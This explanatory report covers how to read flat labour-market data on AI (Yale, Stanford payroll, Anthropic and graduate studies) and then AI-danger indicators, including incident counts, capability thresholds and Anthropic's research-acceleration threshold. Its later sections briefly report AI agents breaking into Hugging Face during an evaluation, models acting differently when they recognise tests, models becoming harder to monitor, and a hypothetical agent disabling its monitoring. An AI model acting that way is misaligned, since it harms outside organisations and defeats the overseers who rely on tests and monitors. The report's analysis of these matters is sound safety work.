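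The bureau first estimates monthly job growth before all employers have reported, then revises the estimate as more reports arrive. By December 2026 it had cut its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000, which is nearly flat. Revisions can also turn a flat reading into an increase.

A survey can also leave out the people most affected. Anthropic found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but many people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Others may stop looking for work and no longer be counted as unemployed. Slower hiring could therefore hurt young people without raising the unemployment rate of any exposed occupation. To check for this, Anthropic also counted how many young workers started new jobs.

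In these cases, checking the number of responses, the date of the last measurement and who could be counted will usually reveal the problem. The problem is harder to spot when the people who hold the data have a reason to keep them private. Newman suspected that outsiders would never see how much AI was speeding up research inside AI companies. If a company stops publishing a figure, the last value may stay in other people's tables for months and look like a flat reading.

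A missing figure can itself be evidence. Suppose a company would publish a reassuring result 90% of the time and an alarming one only 50% of the time. An alarming result is then five times as likely to go unpublished as a reassuring one (50% versus 10%). Someone who had put the chance of an alarming result at 10% should raise it to about 36% if no result is published. If the company had credibly promised beforehand to publish every result, a missing result would more likely mean that it had not finished the test.

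## What the employment and output indicators show

Two university teams regularly report on how AI is affecting American jobs, and their main findings seem to conflict. The Budget Lab at Yale has found no sign that AI has changed the overall mix of occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are falling further behind other young workers. Much of the later research examines whether the gap Stanford found also appears in other data, and whether AI caused it.

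### Yale's measure of occupational change

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations it does well. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and their colleagues at the Budget Lab looked for such a shift in a report that came out on 1 October 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). Friedman, who writes a newsletter on Substack, explains that they used the Current Population Survey to build an index of occupational dissimilarity. The usual formula for such an index is:

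D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(start)|

Here sᵢ is the share of workers in occupation i. Suppose the shares of three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 46%, 31% and 23%. The changes are 4, 1 and 3 points, so the index is half their sum, or 4%. This means 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compares the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. It reports that the mix of occupations changed slightly faster this time. But the faster change began before ChatGPT, so AI may not have been the main cause.

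They also sorted occupations by AI exposure, using the share of tasks on which ChatGPT could save a worker significant time. The percentages of workers in high, medium and low exposure jobs had hardly changed. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen either.

The historical comparison has a weakness, because office computers have no clear launch date like ChatGPT's, and starting the computer era a few years earlier or later could make the benchmark faster or slower. Computers also eventually transformed office work, so a similar pace after three years is compatible with AI doing the same. The Brookings article treats the result as a sign that AI resembles a "normal technology" more than the rapid takeoff in AI 2027. That goes further than the data allow, because both views predicted a flat reading in October 2025. Even in AI 2027, AI starts taking jobs in noticeable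 numbers only in late 2026.

Brookings acknowledges that the method might miss small disruptions but says it would "clearly detect if the house was burning down". The index would also miss a fall in employment if every occupation shrank by the same percentage, because the shares would stay the same. Friedman objects that such tools can't measure how work itself is changing. A programmer who now spends the day checking AI's code is still counted as a programmer in the survey. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI has left work unchanged, but it doesn't affect the finding that exposed occupations have kept their share of jobs.

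According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis a year later, on 14 October 2026, still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations still had not clearly changed in line with AI's spread.

### Stanford's payroll data

The Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms with over 26 million US workers. Its main sample consists of firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, enough to follow small groups, such as customer service staff in their early twenties, that the Current Population Survey is too small to track.

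The team ranks occupations by exposure and divides them into fifths. Its main ranking uses GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double a worker's speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | about +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | about +4% |
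| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

The 19% gap comes from the last two rows. If employment of young workers in exposed jobs had grown by 10%, as it did in less exposed jobs, it would have reached 110% of its 2022 level. It was 89%, and 1 − 89/110 is 0.19. Nearly half of the gap therefore reflects growth in less exposed jobs, so a hiring slump at warehouses or restaurants could narrow it without any improvement for young programmers.

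The number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs also fell, by at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed jobs. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and other jobs, but the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed professions.

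Richardson's monthly *Canaries Dashboard* provides later readings. In July, employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed ones. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 was down 1.3%.

### Comparisons within the same firm

A gap in employment growth between occupations can arise because of the firms that employ them. Suppose a software company, where most young staff have exposed jobs, loses customers and cuts every occupation by 10%, while a hospital, where few young staff have exposed jobs, expands every occupation by 10%. Across the two employers combined, young people's employment in exposed jobs would fall relative to other jobs, although each employer changed all its occupations by the same percentage.

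*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared workers of the same age, at the same firm and in the same month, whose jobs were more or less exposed to AI. This removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally. With data to September 2025, the paper reported a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. The regression estimate is 15 log points, which is a fall of about 14% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, or a rise of about 16% in the least exposed relative to the most exposed.

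In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues no longer lead with this comparison. They emphasise the simpler 19% gap because it requires no modelling choices. The earlier 16% headline figure measures something different, so the two can't be compared to show a change over time. On the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

The revision also improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure ratings and filled in many missing codes. An appendix shows the effect on the within-firm estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, in log points relative to the least exposed fifth. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no real difference.

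| Data and rule for including firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, strict rule | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, same strict rule | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, looser rule | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Under the original rule, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant. The second most exposed fifth now shows a larger decline. If AI were the cause, the most exposed jobs should have declined at least as much. Exposure ratings are rough, so workers in neighbouring fifths may differ little in how much AI they face, but the evidence that AI is responsible is still weaker than it looked in 2025.

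Researchers who change their headline measure after seeing the results can pick the more striking one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also published the old estimates, so readers can check. But the 19% figure does not control for how well each firm was doing, and that control made the 16% figure persuasive. The team calls its findings descriptive, so anyone who quotes 19% as AI's effect is claiming more than the team does.

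### Interest rates, education and other explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so higher borrowing costs could explain a fall in hiring that looks like an effect of AI. The revised study tests this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in some respect other than their exposure to AI. The figures below show how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth. They come from firms with records going back to 2018.

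| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates make almost no difference. Occupations that are more sensitive to them tend to be less exposed to AI. Builders, for example, are very sensitive to rates but little exposed to AI. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office employers.

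Education matters most, but the payroll data can't show which of two explanations is right. The pandemic may have left recent students less prepared for professional jobs, in which case 9 points is closer to AI's effect and may still be too high. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect, so 18 points would be the better estimate.

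The pandemic also complicates the starting point. By mid-2020, young workers in exposed jobs had gained about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed jobs, and they then lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, in late 2022, but the fall continued for about another 17 points and left the exposed jobs below where they started.

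Tariffs are another possible influence. Anthropic lists trade policy and the business cycle among the things that could obscure AI's effects. Tariffs probably hurt factories more than offices. If so, they would reduce employment in jobs less exposed to AI and make the Stanford gap smaller, so they are more likely to hide an effect of AI than to create the appearance of one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the survey, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point lead for exposed jobs. The Census Bureau had changed how it estimates migration, which altered the weight given to each respondent in 2024. Weighting respondents equally raises the survey's gap to 4.7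 points, little more than a third of the ADP figure.

Most of the disagreement concerns one part of the economy:

| Sector | ADP: exposed jobs compared with least exposed | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The close match in office industries is good evidence that the gap there is not limited to ADP's customers. But 19% is probably too high for the whole country, because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and jobs exposed to AI, and some young people may have found similar work at small firms outside the sample.

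### How both readings can be true

A gap as large as the one Stanford found would barely affect Yale's index. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in November 2022, which is about 4% of all workers. Their employment fell 21 points behind that of other young workers, a gap equal to about 0.8% of total employment.

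If all the missing workers had taken less exposed jobs, the index would have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points in three and a half years. If the gap were only as large as in the government survey, the rise would have been 0.1 to 0.3 points. Ordinary career changes and sampling error could easily hide either amount. Yale's flat reading was therefore about equally likely whether or not young workers were losing ground, so it isn't evidence against the Stanford result.

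The teams also agree that there has been no widespread job loss. The Brookings article describes Yale's results as consistent with evidence of harm to early-career workers.

### Exposure measured by the companies that sell AI

Nearly all of this research depends on exposure measures that come partly from AI companies. Yale's team considered Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models the best available source on AI use at work, but coding and writing dominated them, partly because Claude has a reputation for being good at both. Brookings calls on Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to publish comparable data.

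Anthropic's study from March 2026 introduced a measure called observed exposure. It counts the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people use Claude for at work. A task that Claude does automatically gets full weight, and one in which it assists a person gets half. An occupation's score also depends on how much working time each task takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

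The Yale team found little correlation between exposure and use, whereas Anthropic describes the two as highly correlated. The findings differ largely because use is a better predictor of exposure than exposure is of use. Language models could in theory speed up about 97% of the tasks for which people use Claude, but people use it for only a fraction of the tasks that models could speed up. In computing and mathematical jobs, models could speed up 94% of tasks, and Claude covered 33%. Theoretical exposure is therefore a poor guide to whether people are using AI for a task, and so to where effects should appear first.

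Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment, but it also examined how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Each month about 2% of them entered occupations with no observed exposure, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% below the 2022 level, a difference that was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall for workers over 25. This is useful support for Stanford's result because it comes from a different source, the Current Population Survey. But the young people who did not enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college, and surveys often record job changes wrongly.

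Workers in the most exposed quarter also earn 47% more on average than those with zero exposure and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything that affects well-paid workers with graduate degrees differently from other workers could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Anthropic is publishing while the effects are still unclear because it hopes that settling its method "before meaningful effects have emerged" will make later findings more reliable than analyses that start after the event. It also hopes to identify vulnerable jobs before people lose them. It points to past difficulties in measuring and predicting such effects. Economists still disagree about the effects of industrial robots and of trade with China, and a well-known study judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade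 later. Anthropic's argument works only if the method stays fixed, and observed exposure will change as Claude's customers and abilities do. Publishing results under both the original and the updated scores would solve this.

The Stanford results do not depend on any one company's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10–13% since November 2022. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one ranking produced the gap, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused it, because most rankings put office work near the top, and office work could be declining for another reason.

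The most specific evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. The Stanford team compared occupations where workers mainly had Claude do tasks for them with occupations where it mainly helped, and found that employment of young workers fell in the first group. A one-standard-deviation increase in automated use was associated with employment growth about 10 points lower for ages 22 to 25, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. This evidence relies entirely on Anthropic's data, so a second company's figures would be a valuable check.

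### Graduates looking for work in summer 2026

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should find it harder to get work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this with Current Population Survey data up to August 2026. It covers people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

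They then checked whether recent graduates had done worse than older graduates, and worse than people of the same age without degrees. Suppose unemployment rose from 7% to 8% among recent graduates and from 2.5% to 3% among older graduates. The difference between the two increases, 0.5 percentage points, would be the estimated rise specific to recent graduates. The comparison with older graduates helps to account for a weak market for professionals, and the comparison with young people without degrees helps to account for a weak market for beginners.

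Graduate unemployment did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either, so discouraged graduates are unlikely to explain why the official rate stayed flat.

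The study does not rule out some effects. If AI had been raising graduate unemployment since 2023, most of the earlier summers would already include part of the increase, and the comparison would understate it. An earlier baseline would be difficult to use because the pandemic disrupted those years. Comparing graduates with other groups would also miss any harm common to both. Recent graduates are a small part of the survey, so a modest rise in their unemployment might not be statistically significant.

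A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. Stanford's data would show one fewer analyst, but the unemployment rate would not change. The two results are therefore consistent if young people are mostly finding other work, perhaps for less pay. In the ADP sample, employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026.

The disagreement over remote work is harder to resolve. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of a link between unemployment in different occupations in 2026 and the availability of remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same statistical method to ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires,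 and remote work did not. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, so small differences between samples can change which factor appears responsible.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of jobs that employers never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers argue that the missing workers were never hired, rather than losing jobs they already had.

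The size of the shortfall depends on extending an old trend for about seven years. White-collar employment growth just 0.7 percentage points a year below that trend, for any reason, would produce the entire shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons. The fall of 700,000 is firmer because it doesn't depend on an assumed trend, but it starts soon after that boom, when employers may have had more staff than they wanted.

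Job adverts provide some evidence that points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy had barely changed. Adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring, partly because AI makes them so easy to write that employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

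Even this shift is small in national terms. Based on total employment of about 164 million, white-collar jobs fell from roughly 20.3% of employment to 19.5% in three and a half years. The country could lose 700,000 of these jobs and still have an ordinary unemployment rate, provided that people found work elsewhere.

### Output and productivity

AI's effects are easier to see in spending than in productivity. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, found a sharp rise in investment in data centres and their equipment. This demand has pushed up the prices of components such as memory chips enough to raise headline inflation. AI developers also account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

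They attribute the weak productivity effect partly to most firms using AI lightly or not at all, even though adoption is growing fast. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. On jobs, the paper mainly reviews other people's research, including studies like those above, so its conclusion of "small and somewhat mixed" should not count as another independent indicator that shows no change.

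Output statistics could miss some of the gain. Software prices have risen, and Carollo and colleagues think this may partly reflect new AI features. If a program costs 10% more because it does 10% more, buyers get more output at the same real price, but statisticians who treated the whole increase as inflation would record no growth. The same problem affects many improving products, so it can explain a flat indicator only if it has recently become worse.

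### What the evidence rules out and what it leaves possible

By autumn 2026, AI had not caused mass job loss in the United States. In Stanford's sample, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown only about two points less than average, and experienced workers in exposed jobs had done well. An effect large enough to empty whole professions would have shown up in every source, however it measured exposure. Layoffs are also unlikely to be the main reason for young workers' difficulties, because fewer of them were leaving their jobs. Layoffs may still be rising in particular places, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of an increase among exposed graduates in California.

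AI could still be having a substantial effect on beginners. If the gap Stanford found applied to the whole country and AI had caused all of it, about 1.3 million fewer young people would have exposed jobs than if those jobs had kept pace with others. Scaling the gap down to match the government survey gives roughly 200,000 to 500,000. If weaker education or the end of the pandemic boom explains the gap, AI's share could be close to zero. These figures don't measure how many people are out of work, because many of the young people concerned have other jobs.

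Tracking whether the gap spreads to slightly older workers would help to narrow the range. Among people aged 26 to 30 at firms with records back to 2018, the Stanford team's main sample for this comparison, employment growth in the most exposed fifth was 4.8 points behind the least exposed, which is not a statistically significant difference. At firms with records back to 2021, the difference was 7.4 points, which is significant. People who could not get a first job in an exposed occupation at 23 will soon reach this age group without that experience, so the gap could spread to older workers even if AI never replaces an experienced worker. Hiring rates for people in their late twenties would help to distinguish this effect from a new loss of demand.

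## Recording whether AI is becoming more dangerous

Employment statistics cover millions of people, so a large enough change eventually shows up in them. The worst dangers from AI are harder to record because they may be very unlikely in any one year. Nobody has yet recorded an AI catastrophe. If the chance of one had been 1 in 10,000 each year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, four years without a catastrophe would have been almost certain. If the chance had been 1 in 20 each year, the probability of four years without one would still have been 81%. The lack of a recorded catastrophe therefore does little to show whether the annual risk is tiny or alarming.

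People who want to know whether the danger is growing have to use less direct indicators. The most common ones can all stay flat while the danger grows, or rise while it doesn't.

| Indicator | Why it might stay flat although danger is growing | Why it might rise although danger is not |
|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Nobody notices or reports the harm | More people use AI, or more of them report problems |
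| Developers' tests against danger thresholds | Ability grows but stays below the threshold, or the tests miss it | The developer lowers the threshold, or testers get better at drawing out abilities |
| Individual events | Defenders prevent the harm, or attackers stay hidden | One dramatic case attracts attention to a problem that is no more common |

### What a count of zero shows

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of going wrong. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find an upper 95% bound on p by asking which value would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

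(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

They call this the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For example, if a developer tests an AI agent 300 times and it never tries to switch off its monitoring, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate could be far lower, even zero. But if staff give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 attempts a day. The developer would need about 3 million trials with no attempts to lower the bound to one in a million.

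The approximation is poor for small numbers. For four years without a catastrophe, it gives a bound of 75% a year, but the exact bound is 53%. Counting 48 months instead of four years gives about 6% a month, which is still 53% over a year. The bound would fall to 1% a year only after about 300 years without a catastrophe. Few people think the danger is anywhere near 53% a year, but they have to base that view on something other than the number of years without a catastrophe.

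Years without a catastrophe also do little to settle the dispute that Rosenberg and colleagues studied. The concerned group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. Spread evenly from 2023, that is about 0.4% a year, so even if this group was right, there was a 98.5% chance of four years without one.

The rule of three also depends on assumptions that often fail for AI. It assumes that the probability stays the same, but developers keep releasing more capable models, so a year without incidents using 2024 models is weak evidence about 2026 models. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 tests are really 30 situations, each worded in ten ways, and the agent always responds the same way to every wording of a situation, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%.

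The trials must also resemble the use that people are worried about. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Even if none of those chats involved misuse, the public's rate of misuse could be well above 3 in 133 million, because contractors doing paid work are unlikely to behave like people seeking a weapon. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

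Finally, the rule assumes that monitors catch every event. If they catch only half of an agent's attempts, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The UK AI Security Institute finds that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, so a record with no events may become weaker evidence even as the number of trials grows.

### Incident counts

Lesser harms are common enough to count. The AI Index reported 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Its figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news article. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports about the same event.

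Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. If incidents were independent, the difference between the two years would typically vary by about √(233 + 362), or 24, and the actual difference was 129. But one popular fraud tool could produce many related incidents, so the true variation is probably larger.

Even a real rise in incidents does not mean that each use of AI has become more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22%. That rate rose only if use grew by less than 55%. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot would want the rate, while a government planning for total harm would want the count.

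More reporting could have the same effect as more use. Suppose the number of incidents stayed at 1,165 a year while the share that reached the database rose from 20% to 31%. The count would still rise from 233 to 361. Reporting could also fall, for example if journalists lost interest in chatbot errors that no longer seemed new, and the count could then stay flat while incidents rose.

The count also gives a minor error and a death equal weight. Counting deaths or large financial losses separately would help, because reporting habits probably affect these less. But such counts would be small, and zeros would again be hard to interpret.

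### Tests against danger thresholds

AI developers also test for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them to cause harm. Google's policy sets "critical capability levels" (CCLs), at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its levels for AI research as "CCL not reached", so Google has published an indicator that shows no change.

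The entry shows that Google assessed a particular model and did not conclude that it had reached a stated level. This is useful because it commits Google to a claim that others can check later. If a later model reaches the level, the earlier entry also helps narrow down when the change happened.

A result of "not reached" does not show how close the model came to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 and three successive models score 20, 50 and 79. All three would get this same result, although a reader who saw the scores would expect the next model to cross. A forecast can add information that the result leaves out. FutureSearch, for example, put the chance that Google would report a crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%.

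Testers can also miss an ability because they give a model poor tools or too little time. Danger depends on safeguards as well as ability. Constantin notes that Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict in the report that disclosed the 11-month gap.

Thresholds can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Two reports may therefore use different definitions even if both list a threshold as "not reached". Revising a poor threshold is sensible, but comparing the results would require reassessing the older models under the new definition.

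### The Hugging Face break-in and the PHP flaws

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents took part, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Redwood Research and METR. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

The break-in proved that AI agents can attack an outside organisation without anyone intending it, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks will happen. If serious break-ins occur independently and at a steady rate, seeing one in a year is compatible with a true average as low as one every 40 years or as high as between five and six a year. An incident database would count the break-in as one incident, however many agents took part.

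Understanding even this very public event required private evidence. MINT Research reports that the investigators reached major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. They also used AI to help analyse the agents' records, but the AI repeatedly left out evidence and was overconfident.

The October scare over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, ended with far less visible harm. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using AI models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. But by 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks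 remain elusive* (2026).

Attackers did break into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. This helps in interpreting the flat reading, because it shows that people were trying to use the flaws and that the attacks worked on unrepaired machines. Quick repairs and temporary limits on access to some large sites probably explain at least part of the lack of reported harm. But five days is a short time, and an intruder can break in quietly and wait weeks before doing any damage. "None reported by 26 October" is therefore a sounder entry than "no harm".

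The two cases would also be hard to place on a single scale of danger. A count of serious flaws discovered with AI would rise in both, even though AI agents attacked in July and AI first helped defenders find the flaws in October.

### How Anthropic defines accelerated research

The hardest danger to see from outside may be AI speeding up its own development until people can no longer follow it. Anthropic has a threshold for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it plans to take as its models improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company would meet the threshold if it built a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brought as much improvement as two would have before.

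The doubling counts only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

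Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight:

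pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that faster work uses up the easier ideas sooner, and suggests that the labour figure might now be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

By this reasoning, AI could triple researchers' output and the company could still correctly report that it had not met the threshold. Researchers' productivity might therefore be a leading indicator of the overall pace, but it is hard to measure. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for its staff survey, citing the sample size, the framing and the broad questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked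 the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. These objections were to Anthropic's argument and did not show that the risk was high.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

By August 2026, Anthropic was saying publicly that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

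METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The risks could be low even if the models had crossed it, because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

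METR published the review on 5 November together with a broader assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

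The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though other factors had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. The estimate covers test scores, and METR is unsure how these relate to wider real-world ability.

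Since the confidence interval extends well to either side of 2, the index could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, read the whole assessment as showing that it had. Anthropic's own public position changed within days:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| August | Indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
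| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to recognise one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | It did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

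Anthropic made the October and November statements to investors as part of preparing to sell shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found the "imminently" wording among the new risk factors in the 2 November filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of the final decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone watching only those pages would have missed the change.

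The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one was about a single model and the other was about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic wrote that it was basing its decision on what it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Letting a forecast trigger the threshold makes sense because faster progress takes time to detect. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and individual models typically land about 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the index will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, which could easily be chance. After a year it will be 10 points above, but the company will have spent that year working at the faster pace without the extra precautions.

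Those precautions include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models pursue the intended goals. Its stricter recommendations for the whole industry are separate, and it says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

### A still public record and moving private evidence

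A yes-or-no record of the threshold would have shown "not met" through August, October and early November, then "met" on 10 November. That would have suggested a sudden change that week, although METR estimates that progress has been faster since October 2025, and Anthropic's private figures were close to the threshold by summer.

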